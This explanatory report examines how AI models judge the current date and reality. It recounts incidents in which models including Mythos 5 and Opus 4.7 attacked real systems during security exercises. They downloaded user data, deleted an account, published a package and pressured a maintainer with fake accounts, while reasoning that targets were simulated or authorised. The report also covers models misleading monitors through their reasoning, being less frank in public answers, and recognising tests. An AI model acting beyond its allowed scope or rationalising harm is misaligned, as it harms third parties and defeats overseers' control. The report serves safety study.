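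By 31 August the explanation had changed. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) lists two alignment failures. One is "motivated reasoning", in which the models may have interpreted signs of the real internet in a way that let them keep their original belief. The other is recklessness, a willingness to do harm to solve the exercise. In September, Anthropic conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said it believed. It now uses the term "biased reasoning", meaning that a model interprets evidence selectively, in ways that help to justify its actions.

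Biased reasoning need not involve lying. A buyer who loves a house can overlook the damp in good faith. Anthropic found no evidence that Mythos 5 was explicitly aware of being misleading, but it did find that the model could interpret the evidence from the run correctly when shown it in a separate context.

The researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the tool results from the run (what the model saw after each action), one at a time. The copies judged that 79 per cent of the results probably came from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly labelled new evidence as real in only three cases (about 1 per cent of its actions). It had described 72 per cent of the results as part of the simulation and had ignored the question of whether the rest were real.

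Part of that gap has an innocent explanation. The fresh copies had not read any instructions about a simulation, and the researchers asked them outright whether each result looked real. A model with good reason to trust its instructions should read a realistic login page as a sign of a well-made exercise. But it should also reconsider as such pages pile up. Mythos 5 didn't, and when security scanners installed its package, it took them for scripted actors in the exercise.

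The comparison is fairer for the internal research model, because it covers only the stretch in which that model was actively reasoning about whether the internet was real. Fresh copies classified 66 per cent of the evidence as pointing to the real internet. In the original run, the model classified 31 per cent that way, 38 per cent as a sign of simulation and 24 per cent as ambiguous. The original run was not a fluke, because the model reached the wrong conclusion 75 per cent of the time when the researchers replayed this stretch.

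The internal model could also describe its own bias. A researcher suggested to the model that it had treated signs of a simulation as decisive and explained away signs of reality. In every reply the model conceded at least part of this, and in 28 per cent it also concluded that the environment was real. Because the question was leading, these replies are weaker evidence than the replays.

### Better evidence, same actions

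Anthropic used resampling to test whether the models' stated beliefs affected what they did. The researchers chose two early points in Mythos 5's run, one where it was only exploring (action 58) and one where it was about to commit to publishing the package (action 67). They edited what the model had just seen to look more clearly real or more clearly simulated, for example by adding real or fake certificate details, and let the model continue for five turns.

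At action 67, showing the model evidence that its target was real raised the share of reruns in which it wrote that the target might be real from about 11 to 88 per cent. Yet it acted outside its test environment in about 45 per cent of reruns, whichever version it saw. At action 58 it did so more often, in 74 to 89 per cent of reruns, but again the evidence made no significant difference. In one rerun the model wrote that this "looks like the real index… or a very complete simulation… proceeding regardless".

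If the attack had depended on the model believing its target was fake, far fewer reruns should have gone ahead once the model doubted this. The same should be true if the attack had depended on an argument for that belief, such as the one based on the date. But the edits Anthropic describes were to certificates and other signs of a live service, not to the date. A rerun that changed only the date would directly test whether the attack depended on the date argument.

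The model also grew more confident that its actions would not affect real systems, even though it was seeing far more of the real internet than at the start. The researchers paused the run at many points and asked whether its actions might have real effects. Shortly after committing to publish the package, the model acknowledged in about 88 per cent of its answers that they might, though usually as a hedge, such as a 10 per cent chance. The rate fell to about 15 per cent by action 250 and was close to zero when the package went online. The model had cited the "simulated clock" early in the run, when it still acknowledged some risk in most of its answers.

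When the model did admit a risk, the researchers asked why it was continuing. In 56 per cent of cases it withdrew the admission and insisted that everything was certainly simulated. It stopped or scaled back its actions in only 7 per cent.

Anthropic suspects that the model kept going largely because it had already started. The researchers inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. When the reminder was the last thing the model had read, it stopped in 90 per cent of reruns. When three turns of its own work followed the reminder, it stopped in 40 per cent, and without a reminder it never stopped. A model that is already partway through a task may accept a poor argument about the date that it would reject at the start.

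### When belief did matter

Hints had failed, but a plain statement worked. In another set of reruns, the researchers added a line stating that the machine at the other end was a live host on the public internet and not an emulation. Mythos 5 then never tried to publish the package by its original route, although in 22 per cent of reruns it looked for a simulated way to do so.

The internal research model also responded to plain statements about whether its situation was real. When the researchers reran it from the point where it had recognised a real company, it backed off within ten actions in only 5.5 per cent of reruns, so its original decision to stop looks lucky. It never backed off when they replaced the company's name with a fictitious one. The researchers then wrote the opening of the model's reasoning themselves. The model stopped in every rerun when that opening called the situation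 real, in 14 per cent when it was neutral, and in none when it called the internet simulated.

If the talk of simulation had been only an excuse, the models should have ignored these statements or explained them away, as Mythos 5 had done with the certificates. Instead, they mostly left alone the systems they had accepted as real. The problem is that they took a lot of convincing. The result with the written opening also needs some caution, because a passage that begins by declaring a target real often concludes that the writer should leave it alone, and the model may have been continuing this familiar kind of text.

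Pressure to finish the task seems to be part of why the internal model had such difficulty accepting that its environment was real. When the researchers showed it only unambiguous evidence of reality, it attacked nothing, but it always began to look for other targets that might be simulated. In a different test, they changed the instructions so that the model could end the task without penalty if its environment had failed. It then gave up within four turns of finding its target gone in every rerun. Once it had begun debating whether the internet was real, it gave up within ten turns in only 40 per cent of reruns.

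A clock can't settle the matter as those plain statements did, because anyone can change it. Anthropic now advises testers to phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of claims, such as "You do not have internet access". A model can obey the instruction without first working out where it is or what year it is.

### Excuses that don't need a date

In another of the incidents, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was real and attacked anyway. After failing to find the flag on the intended machine, it came across a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional one. It downloaded user data and deleted an account. When Anthropic's researchers asked during reruns whether the company was real, the model said yes in 89 per cent of its answers. But in 75 per cent of its answers it also claimed to be authorised, on the grounds that it could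 reach the company from the exercise's network and that the names matched.

Further evidence that the situation was real made little difference to Opus 4.7 either. When the researchers inserted a registration record showing that the business was years old, the share of reruns in which the model engaged with the company's systems went from 69 to 67 per cent. A banner on the company's system forbidding access cut the share to 23 per cent, and in most of those reruns the model only read and changed nothing. A firm note in the user's turn cut it to zero. Opus 4.7's mistake was about permission, so the correct date could not have fixed it.

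In the fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 treated the machines it attacked as part of the exercise in 87 per cent of its reasoning passages, though it never called its environment simulated. It had tried to abandon the task eight times, but the command for doing so didn't work.

Mythos 5 also gave varying reasons when Anthropic recreated the exercise in an actual simulation. It took at least one severely harmful action in 82 per cent of 150 runs. In about three-quarters of those harmful runs, it treated the whole environment as simulated. In the rest, it accepted that the infrastructure was real but assumed the people and accounts it encountered were bots or actors. It never did severe harm after writing that both the infrastructure and the people were real. Perhaps the model has to think that nobody real is involved before it will act, or perhaps it produces that thought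 whenever it is about to act. The recreated exercise can't easily distinguish between these explanations, partly because the model was right that it was in a simulation.

Dates came up again when Anthropic wrote twelve scenarios to provoke biased reasoning. In one, a model noted that the environment gave the date as 1 August 2026 and objected: "If this were real internet in reality (2025), the cert dates would be 2025". The clock and the certificates were consistent with each other and conflicted only with the model's assumption that it was still 2025.

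Gemini 3 made the same mistake when it took a newsletter for fiction, even though disbelieving the date did not help it edit. A model can therefore have an outdated sense of the year without any motive. In a security exercise, the model can use that mistake as an argument for continuing. The view that models mistake the present for fiction and the view that they make excuses may both be right about the same sentence. The first explains where the argument comes from, and the second explains why the model accepts it so easily.

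Training may encourage in models a broader habit of assuming that their surroundings are simulated. Many training tasks are simulations, and Anthropic suspects that this biases models towards concluding that they are in one whenever they are unsure. In about 0.025 per cent of Mythos 5's reinforcement learning episodes, the model justified reckless, dishonest or destructive behaviour by reasoning that its surroundings were simulated. In one episode, it used a colleague's credit card without clear permission on the grounds that it was in a sandbox, which was true. The behaviour became rarer as training went on, so training did not obviously reward it, and Anthropic found no single root cause.

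The company now regrets leaving certain tasks out of Mythos 5's training. These tasks set an impossible goal and reward the model only for accepting that it can't be reached. A version trained with a broader set of such tasks averaged 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where 1 is best, compared with 4.1 for the final Mythos 5.

### Whether the model knew better

Biased reasoning can be sincere, and it is hard to tell from the outside whether Mythos 5's was. Anthropic had already reported in the model's system card, based on earlier tests, that Mythos 5 sometimes acted recklessly in pursuit of a user's goals, and that its internal activity indicated it was aware of doing something transgressive.

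To study the PyPI incident, the researchers used a tool that turns a model's internal activity into written descriptions. They examined 234 actions for which the model had explicitly called its environment simulated. For 44 of them, the tool's description indicated that the environment was real, although the model had written nothing nearby to that effect. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence because the tool can produce false descriptions. The rate at which the model acknowledged possible harm also rose from 13 to 27 per cent when the researchers told it that its answer was a private note that the operators would not read, which suggests that its public answers were sometimes less frank.

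The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, saw similar behaviour in its own tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of the institute's 43 runs. The institute had deliberately given it internet access. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) describes the worst case, in which the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. No real-world harm resulted.

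The institute then recreated the test in simulation. Mythos 5 frequently reasoned that the people it was targeting were simulated, and *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* calls its justifications for this belief invalid. The model also often attacked in situations where it said, when researchers asked it directly, that attacking would harm real people. A mistake about the year or the setting can't easily explain that. The researchers found similar results in other companies' models, though the problem was particularly prominent in Mythos 5.

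Anthropic made all the measurements from the incidents it disclosed in July and September. It has released the transcript of the PyPI run so that others can examine it, and has agreed to an independent investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. As of early December 2026, METR does not appear to have published its findings. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed a different document for METR, relying on that document alone, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*.

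### Monitors that believed the model

Even a model's sincere belief can mislead the people and programs that supervise it. Anthropic tested whether its monitors would have caught the first three incidents. One monitor uses another Claude model to review recorded runs for sabotage and unusually reckless actions. It flagged only about 1 per cent of Mythos 5's actions and would probably have missed the incident involving that model. Because of Mythos 5's reasoning, the monitor treated the environment as simulated and the activity as therefore allowed.

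When the researchers removed the reasoning and showed the monitor only the users' messages, the actions and their results, it flagged about half. The model's explanation had made the monitor less effective. A monitor that is itself a language model may also have an outdated sense of the year, so an argument based on the clock could seem as reasonable to it as it did to the model.

Hiding the reasoning from monitors would not solve the problem. The same monitor caught the internal research model only because that model eventually wrote in its reasoning that it was doing harm. When the monitor was given only the actions, it flagged nothing, perhaps because they did not reveal that the targets were real. A monitor could read each run twice, once with the reasoning and once without, and raise an alarm if either version looked dangerous, though this would produce more false alarms.

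Other safeguards rely less on the model's account of its situation. Anthropic's newer monitors, which block an action before it happens, reliably caught the behaviour in these incidents. The filters on Claude Fable 5 would have stopped all three runs early, because they block cyberattacks whether or not the target is real.

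## Whether a model holds one date or several

Experiments suggest that a model's sense of the date is less unified than the three views assume when they treat it as a single thing, either right or wrong. A model can give the correct year when asked and still choose verb tenses or facts as though it were an earlier year. A monitor that finds "2026" in a chain of thought therefore can't tell from that alone which year the rest of the model's behaviour reflects.

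### The year in a model's verbs

Van Adrichem and colleagues at Stanford University compared two ways of finding out what year a model treats as the current one. One method infers the year from verb tense, without asking the model for the date. The researchers give the model the words "In 1960 there", and the same phrase for each other year in a range. They then measure how likely the next word is to be "was" or "were", which fit a past year, or "is", "are" or "will", which fit the present or future. The implied year is the first one for which the past-tense verbs are less likely than the others. For example, if "was" is the more likely word after "In 2022 there" but "will" is more likely after "In 2023 there", the model's implied year is 2023.

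The test works on base models, which have learned only to predict text and can't answer questions reliably. Across 13 open base models with training data ending between 2020 and 2023, the implied year differed from the training cutoff by an average of 0.85 years. It was too early for eight models, right for four and too late for one. Adding a month to the prompt reduced the average error slightly, to 0.75 years, although OLMo2-7B then didn't switch tense until January 2029. The researchers found a similar change near the cutoff when they put the verb before the year, as in "The mood was celebratory in 2021".

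The training text explains much of this. The Allen Institute for AI publishes the data behind its OLMo2 models, so the researchers could count which verbs followed the phrase "In [year] there". In the first of two training stages, the most common tense changed at 2020. In the second, which used a smaller, higher-quality collection of text, it changed at 2024. OLMo2-7B's implied year also rose, from 2022 to 2024.

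Van Adrichem and colleagues then copied a small part of OLMo2-7B's internal activity from a run with one year into a run with another, and the verb usually changed to suit the copied year. They compare the process to the way a model recalls a fact about a person or a place. If they are right, the implied year may reflect which verbs people write after which years more than an estimate of the present.

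### The year a model gives when asked

The other measure is the stated year, the year a model gives when asked what year it is. The researchers averaged the answers to ten prompts. Some were direct questions, and others were requests, such as one for a story that starts with the current year.

Base models were bad at inferring the current year. The answers from OLMo2-1B averaged 2011, with a spread of 15 years either way. After supervised fine-tuning, the same model answered 2023 to every prompt, and the average probability it gave its answer rose from about 6 to 60 per cent. Its training data end in 2023, which is also the most common year in the fine-tuning data.

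To separate the effect of learning to answer questions from the effect of the years in the data, the researchers removed every fine-tuning example that contained a number of 1000 or more, which left about three-quarters of the examples. The resulting model consistently gave 2021, so learning to answer questions was enough to make it settle on one year, but not on 2023.

They then fine-tuned eight more copies on data in which they had shifted every year by a fixed amount, from 35 years back to 200 years forward. The stated year matched the shift to within a year in all eight copies, but the implied year did not always do so. When the researchers moved the years back, for targets of 1988, 2005, 2008 and 2017, the implied year was 2020 each time. It moved forward more easily, reaching 2029 for a target of 2029, 2040 for 2041 and 2050 for 2058. But the model trained on dates 200 years too late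 gave the year as 2223 and still switched tense at 2022.

One possible reason for the difference is that the original training text contains a huge number of past-tense sentences about 2005 and few sentences of any kind about 2041, so less of that text conflicts with the new date when fine-tuning moves the year forward. That would not explain the failure at 2223.

### Telling a model what year it is

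Van Adrichem and colleagues also tried the usual way of updating a model's date, which is to give it in the system prompt. They tested all 351 years from 1900 to 2250 on a copy of OLMo2-1B that they had fine-tuned with a system prompt giving the year. The model's stated year matched the prompt for 94.6 per cent of the years tested, and its implied year matched for 1.7 per cent. For a copy fine-tuned without such prompts, the figures were 50.7 and 1.4 per cent.

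Even the 1.7 per cent probably overstates the prompt's influence on the verbs. The implied year stayed between 2019 and 2030 whatever year the prompt gave, so only 12 of the 351 targets could have matched it. The model would have matched a few targets even if it had ignored the prompt.

The researchers also edited the model's weights directly, using existing methods for changing single facts. An edit aimed at the stated year produced the exact target year in all eight cases and left the implied year between 2020 and 2023. An edit aimed at the verbs brought the implied year to within six years of every target and left the stated year at 2022 or 2023. This is the best evidence that the stated and implied years are separate, because each changed while the other stayed about the same.

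OLMo2-1B is tiny by current standards, with about a billion weights. The researchers repeated the prompting test on larger models, counting only exact matches. Some of the results:

| Model | Stated year matches the prompt | Implied year matches the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-7B | 100% | 15.7% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 23.1% | 39.9% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 98.6% | 31.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 29.6% | 25.6% |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 100% | 0.6% |
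| Qwen3.5 9B | 100% | 1.1% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 100% | 53.3% |

Van Adrichem and colleagues conclude that prompting fails to shift the implied year across model families and sizes. That seems too strong for Qwen3.5 27B, which switched tense at exactly the year in the prompt for more than half of the targets. Gemma 3 4B is also an exception, because its verbs followed the prompt more often than its answers did. Size alone doesn't explain the results, because the 27B Gemma did worse than the 12B one on both measures. But the leading commercial models are probably much larger than any in the table, and their verbs might follow a stated date better than OLMo2's do.

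It is also unclear how much the year implied by a model's verbs affects its other behavior. An agent deciding whether to publish software doesn't have to complete the sentence "In 2026 there", so the implied year could be a quirk of grammar with no influence on whether the model accepts a clock's date. A researcher could test this with the weight edits by moving only the implied year to 2026 and checking whether the model then treats a 2026 date as less suspicious.

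### Knowing about a change without using it

Current models show a similar gap in the facts they use. On 1 July 2025, Vietnam merged its 63 provinces into 34 and abolished its districts. Bình Dương province, for example, became part of Ho Chi Minh City. *ViAdminShift* (Phan and Nguyen, 2026) gave 67 models old addresses and asked which province each place is in.

Twenty of the models knew about the reform, in that they gave the new province at least half the time when the question mentioned the 2025 reorganisation. Without that mention, 14 of the 20 gave the new province alone in at most 11 per cent of their answers. Leaving the old province out of the question raised that number to 19, so the models were not simply copying it from the address. Adding only "as of" and a recent month often led the models to give the new province, and six then gave it every time.

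The models' answers depended heavily on where the date appeared. When Phan and Nguyen put the current date in the system prompt and switched reasoning off, 10 of 12 models still gave only the old province in 68 to 100 per cent of their answers. Moving the date into the question, as an "as of" phrase, cut that share by 74 percentage points for OpenAI's GPT-6. With reasoning switched on and the date in the question, seven of eight models never gave the old province alone. Reasoning helped less when the date was in the system prompt, where GPT-6 and Moonshot's Kimi-K3 still gave only the old province in 70 to 78 per cent of their answers.

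Access to a tool for looking up the date didn't help much either. With reasoning again off, five of the six models that had the tool never called it. The sixth, GPT-6-Luna, called it for 29 per cent of the questions and gave the old province every time.

Phan and Nguyen suggest that a date in the system prompt sets the present, while a date in the question sets the period being asked about. A model may then treat late 2026 as the present and still use the old map to answer a question about an old address. That isn't always a mistake, because somebody who names an abolished district might want to know which province it used to belong to.

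To check this, they asked about places by their new names, without mentioning a district, and looked at the names that had also existed before the reform. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 now put the new province first in 85 to 93 per cent of their answers. For these two models, just adding "currently" to a question about an old address worked about as well as adding a date. They seem to have had the correct current map all along and to have treated the original question as one about the past. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash still gave the old province for 82 per cent of the new names, so it seems more likely to be treating the old map as current.

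Most of these comparisons rest on single runs, and Phan and Nguyen designed the tests of where to put the date after seeing their first results. The comparisons also cover only one reform in one language. But they involve recent commercial models, which the verb test does not, and they concern something a user would notice.

### Why a model's knowledge thins out before its cutoff

A model may favor older information about the world partly because far more of its training text reflects it. Whatever the training cutoff, relatively little of that text covers the last months before it.

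Cheng, Marone and colleagues introduced the term "effective cutoff" in *Dated Data* (2024), along with a way to measure it for a particular source. They collected monthly versions of 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia pages from April 2016 to April 2023 and measured how well each model predicted them. The month whose versions a model predicts best is its effective cutoff for Wikipedia. RedPajama, an open model, had a complete copy of Wikipedia from March 2023 in its training data, but it best predicted versions from around mid-2019.

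The training data were public, so Cheng and colleagues could search them for the cause. Much of the text came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and each new crawl collects many old pages along with new ones. Over 80 per cent of the Wikipedia text in RedPajama's data was from before 2023. The filters meant to remove duplicates also missed copies with trivial differences, such as extra spaces. The model had therefore seen many old versions of a page, often more than once each, but usually only one copy of the latest version.

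Removing duplicates can even make the problem worse. The developers of one large dataset deliberately included its newest copy of Wikipedia, from March 2020, three times. Models trained on it had an effective cutoff of March 2020, as intended. A deduplicated version of the dataset dropped the extra copies, and models trained on that version had an earlier effective cutoff.

Another reason recent events are underrepresented in training data is that people keep writing about an event for years, in court reports, histories and passing references. A model trained a month after an event can learn only from the first news stories, and no filter can supply the later texts because they haven't been written yet.

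Van Adrichem and colleagues applied the same Wikipedia measure to OLMo2-1B, whose data end in December 2023. It gave a date of October 2018, five years earlier than the date at which the model's verbs switch tense. They present this as a success for the verb test, whose average error across the 13 models was less than a third of the Wikipedia measure's. The comparison is a little unfair to Cheng and colleagues, who wanted to measure one source at a time rather than recover the cutoff of the whole collection. More interestingly, one small model can have Wikipedia knowledge from 2018, switch verb tense at 2023 and, before fine-tuning, state the year as about 2011.

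Companies rarely publish their training data, so outsiders have to test commercial models with questions. *LLMLagBench* contains 1,713 questions about unpredictable news events from 2021 to 2025 and looks for the dates at which a model's scores suddenly drop. Claude Sonnet 4's scores dropped twice, averaging 1.25 points out of 2 for events up to February 2023, 0.93 from then until December 2024, and almost nothing after that. The scores of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, dropped only once, in September 2023, ten months before the cutoff the benchmark lists for it.

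On the benchmark, at least a dozen models from nine companies have a drop between 12 and 26 February 2023. Pęzik and his colleagues at the University of Lodz, who built it, suspect that multiple drops reflect stages of training, with a main run up to early 2023 and selective updates afterwards. But so many developers are unlikely to have finished a stage of training in the same fortnight. The February drops more likely share a cause, such as a change in the public web data that all the models use or in the difficulty of the questions. Some of the later drops also reflect refusals. Claude Sonnet 4 declined to answer 95 per cent of the questions about events after December 2024, and a developer can train a model to decline questions it could have answered.

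A model that judged the date by how much it remembers about each month would still tend to guess too early, because the last months before its cutoff would look like a time when little had happened.

### Dating a text that gives no date

A model that isn't told the date has to rely on indirect cues. GPT-4 used these well in the small experiment with CNN articles, but much smaller models are far worse at using them.

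Van Adrichem and colleagues replaced the year in their verb test with events, as in "During the Winter Olympics in Milan and Cortina, there". The 29 events ran from 2010 to the 2028 Los Angeles Olympics. OLMo2-1B and OLMo2-7B preferred the past tense throughout, even for events years after their training cutoff. This may be due more to the phrase than to the models, since people mostly begin a sentence with "During the" when describing something that has already happened.

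The researchers also asked the models for the latest instance of 18 things that change regularly, such as the host city of the Summer Olympics or the prime minister of Italy. Each answer implies a range of possible current dates. For example, naming Tokyo as the latest summer host implies a date between 2021 and 2024. The base models gave the answer that was correct at the cutoff only 4 per cent of the time and one that had been correct earlier 81 per cent of the time. The fine-tuned models declined to answer more than half the questions.

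Larger models are better with such clues but have trouble when the clues conflict. *EvolveBench* (Zhu, Liao and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models on several skills, including interpreting historical markers in place of dates and noticing when a document came from a different time than the question. GPT-4o had the best overall average, at 79 out of 100. All 15 struggled with documents from the wrong time. An agent is often in that position, with a current clock, an old manual and web pages from different years.

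Fine-tuning can also change the period a model acts in through vocabulary alone, without any mention of a year. In December 2025, Betley and colleagues reported in *Weird generalization and inductive backdoors* that they had fine-tuned a model to use outdated names for birds, and that it then behaved as if it were the 19th century even on subjects unrelated to birds. The model evidently connected the old names with the period when people used them. The experiment changed the model's weights, so it doesn't show that a few old words in a prompt would have the same effect.

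### Asking a model to go back in time

Economists and historians often want a model to answer as if it were an earlier date. An economist can test how well a model forecasts by comparing its predictions for 2006 with what happened, but only if the model doesn't use its knowledge of 2006. Anyone who tests a model with a clock set in the past has the same problem.

Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?*, tested whether an instruction is enough. One of their prompts, which *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (2026) reproduces, tells the model that its memory ends on 31 December of a given year and that it must assume it has never learned about anything later. This worked about 82.5 per cent of the time for plain facts, such as who was president, and about 70 per cent of the time for the meanings of words. (A model that takes itself to be in 2010 should define "TikTok"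 as the sound of a clock.)

The instruction to treat an earlier date as the present worked only about 19 per cent of the time when later knowledge was relevant but the question didn't mention it. For example, a model told that it is 2018 should expect the Tokyo Olympics in 2020, because nobody in 2018 knew that a pandemic would delay them. On such questions, the models mostly gave answers that reflected later events. They usually failed to ignore the consequences of an event, even though they could usually ignore the event itself when asked about it directly.

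Models that reason before answering did much better on these questions. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded about 70 per cent of the time and OpenAI's o3 about half the time, compared with 12 to 20 per cent for DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o. Gao and colleagues counted a success when the model switched to the answer that fitted the earlier date. A reasoning model can do that by working out what someone in 2018 would have expected, without forgetting anything.

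Vietnam's reform gives a more recent example. When Phan and Nguyen wrote in the system prompt that it was 1 January 2025, every model they tested gave only the old province in at least 80 per cent of its answers. Most of the models did so even without a date, so their results show little about its effect. But on the same questions, Claude Opus 5.5 went from 6 per cent with no date to at least 80 per cent with the false one. A false date in the system prompt can therefore change a current model's answers to direct questions, whether or not the model accepts the date as true.

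In *Fake Date Tests*, Eliseev and Seleznev (2026), two economists at the Bank of Russia, check for hidden knowledge without knowing the right answer. They give a model the same task twice. Both times, they instruct it to use nothing it knows about the world after 15 May 2002, except for three figures: an interest rate of 3 per cent, growth of 3.6 per cent and inflation of 3.5 per cent. One version gives the date as 15 May 2005, when those figures were correct for the United States, and the other gives it as 15 February 2030. In both, they ask for the interest rate a year after the stated date.

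A model that follows the instruction has the same information both times, so its forecasts should look the same over many runs. If it secretly uses what it knows about 2005 and 2006, the forecasts should differ, because it has no such knowledge of 2030. Eliseev and Seleznev also ran a version in which the limit on the model's knowledge matched the supposed current date. They tested Kimi-K2, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V3.1, and all three failed both versions.

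A sample answer from Kimi-K2 shows why a single run can't establish whether a model is predicting or remembering. Given the 2005 date, it said it would use only information from before May 2002, reasoned from how the Federal Reserve had raised rates in the 1990s, and predicted a rate of 5 per cent for May 2006. The Federal Reserve did raise its rate to 5 per cent that month. The model may have remembered the figure and built an argument for it, but the argument is sensible and someone in 2005 could have made it.

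The models could also have failed because the mere mention of 2030 changes how they forecast. Eliseev and Seleznev tested this by allowing knowledge up to August 2025, close to the models' release dates, and varying the supposed current date up to 2035. The forecasts still changed, but much less than they had between the real and fake dates. A model might also have misread the instruction and treated the supposed current date as the limit on its knowledge. The version in which the two dates were the same rules that out, but it can't distinguish the effect of forbidden knowledge from that of the model's richer memory of the months just before the date.

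Liu, Wei and colleagues (2026) measured such leaks more directly in *ExAnte*. They checked that a model knew a fact, such as a company's share price on a certain day, then asked it to predict that fact as if from an earlier date. A prediction within 3 per cent of the real price counted as a leak. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet all leaked, whether the prompt only gave the earlier date, forbade using later information or asked for step-by-step reasoning. The models leaked more when the supposed date was close to the event.

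Some of the benchmark's questions are less convincing because they ask for the exact date of a disaster or an election result while telling the model that it hasn't happened yet. The wording reveals that the event took place, so a model that answers may just be making the best of a contradictory question. The example that Liu and colleagues print is also flawed because it sets the date to 28 January 2012 and asks when the cruise ship *Costa Concordia* ran aground. That happened on 13 January, so the correct answer wouldn't be a leak.

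These results suggest that a model tested with a 2019 date may name the right president and use the right tense while its plans still depend on what it knows about later years. For example, an agent asked to organise a conference for April 2020 might choose an online event because it knows about the pandemic, without giving that reason. A tester who checked only the year the agent stated would not find the cause.

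## Whether a suspicious date makes a model suspect a test and act differently

A wrong date can spoil a test only if the model notices it, takes it as a sign of a test and then behaves differently. A model may stop at any of these steps. When gpt-5-mini saw two conflicting dates in Andon Labs' simulated business, it mentioned them and wrote that it could proceed. Another model might be sure that it was in a test and still behave as it otherwise would.

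How suspicious a date should make a model can mostly be calculated, but very few experiments have tested whether dates actually make models suspicious. Researchers know more about how models act when they suspect a test, which depends on the model and the kind of test it suspects.

### How much suspicion a date deserves

Revising a probability with Bayes' rule requires an estimate of how likely the new evidence would be under each explanation. The figures below are invented to show how the rule works.

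Suppose that 30 per cent of a model's tasks are tests. A date later than the training cutoff appears in 98 per cent of real tasks, because people use a model only after its training has ended. It appears in 60 per cent of tests, because some testers work with old or invented dates. Out of 1,000 tasks, 300 are tests, and 180 of those show a late date. The other 700 are real, and 686 of those show one. The chance that a task with a late date is a test is therefore

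180 / (180 + 686) ≈ 21 per cent.

The model started at 30 per cent, so the late date should have made it slightly less suspicious.

Now suppose the model has only read about late dates in fiction and forecasts, so it expects them in 2 per cent of real tasks instead of 98. It then counts 14 real tasks with late dates instead of 686, and the same sum gives 180 / (180 + 14), or about a 93 per cent chance that the task is a test. Since its only mistake is the 2 per cent figure, telling it that late dates are normal will help, but thinking for longer won't.

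The same mistake makes the model underestimate the chance of a test when the date is old. In this example, a date from before the cutoff appears in 120 tests and 14 real tasks, so it should raise the model's estimate to 90 per cent. A model that makes the mistake would estimate 15 per cent.

Disagreement between two clocks can be strong evidence of a test. Suppose 30 per cent of tasks are tests, and the clocks disagree in 10 per cent of tests and 0.2 per cent of real tasks. In every 1,000 tasks, they disagree in 30 tests and 1.4 real tasks, so a model that sees them disagree has a 96 per cent chance of being in a test. Agreement is slight evidence against a test. It lowers the chance only from 30 to 28 per cent, because the clocks agree in most tests too. Claude Mythos 5 made the opposite inference when it took agreement about 2026 as a sign of a good simulation. *Alignment Investigation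 of Mythos 5's behaviour*, from the UK AI Security Institute, lists this among the model's invalid arguments, because a lack of inconsistencies is evidence against a simulation.

The results also depend on how common tests are. If only one task in a hundred is a test, a late date leaves the chance below 1 per cent, the mistaken model reaches 23 per cent, and two conflicting clocks justify only 34 per cent. (The earlier example of a 327-day gap reached 95 per cent from the same starting point because it assumed that such large conflicts are much rarer in real use.)

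In a security exercise, the model already knows it is being tested, but it needs to work out whether the machine it is about to attack belongs to the exercise. The current date barely helps, because both a real server and any decent copy would show it.

### The best guess when nothing states the date

If the context gives no clue to the current date, a model's best estimate is its training cutoff, plus the usual delay before release, plus about half of a model's time in service. For Claude Fable 5, that is early December 2026, ten months after the cutoff.

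A single date makes the guess look more certain than it is. If people use Fable 5 evenly over the one year that Anthropic guarantees, 56 per cent of the use falls in 2026 and 44 per cent in 2027. If the model stays in service for two years, 28 per cent falls in 2026, 50 per cent in 2027 and 22 per cent in 2028, so the best single guess becomes 2027. Use probably declines over time, because many people move to a newer model when one appears, and that would make the best guess somewhat earlier.

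Because its training data end before its release, the model also has to estimate the delay between the two. Older models' delays aren't a perfect guide. OpenAI released GPT-4 a year and a half after its cutoff, while Anthropic released Fable 5 after a little over four months.

A model that misjudges its training cutoff will carry the error into its guess of the current date. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, placed its cutoff nine months too early, so adding ten months to it gives February 2025 instead of November 2025. Since models tend to place their cutoff too early, they should add more time than the release delay and service life alone suggest.

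Developers and outside evaluators test a model in the months between its cutoff and its release, when the public can't use it. A date two months after the cutoff is therefore better evidence of a test than a date a year after it. During the incident at the UK institute in July 2026, Mythos 5 offered the 2026 date as proof that its target was simulated. The institute's researchers rejected the argument because "Mythos 5 was deployed in June 2026."

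### How researchers measure suspicion

The simplest way to check whether a model suspects a test is to read what it writes. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, researchers at the Mila institute in Quebec gave six open models 1,000 prompts from a test of honesty and collected three answers to each. GPT-5.4 scored every answer from 0 (no sign that the model knew it was being tested) to 3 (the model changed its strategy because it knew). At least 93.9 per cent of each model's answers scored 0.

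The rate can be far higher in other models and tests. Li and colleagues cite a report by Apollo Research, which evaluates models for deception, that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being tested in up to a third of runs in some of its tests. They also cite Anthropic's finding that the rate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 20 to 80 per cent during training. They treat the rate of written suspicion as a lower bound on how often a model recognises a test.

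Researchers can also ask the model directly. In simulated security exercises at the UK institute, Mythos 5 reasoned in only 2 per cent of runs that it might be in an alignment test, which checks whether a model behaves as its developers intend. When the researchers asked afterwards what the exercise was for, 45 per cent of the model's answers identified it as at least partly an alignment test. Some of that difference may come from the question. Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* that asking a model whether something looks like a test may be what makes it suspect one.

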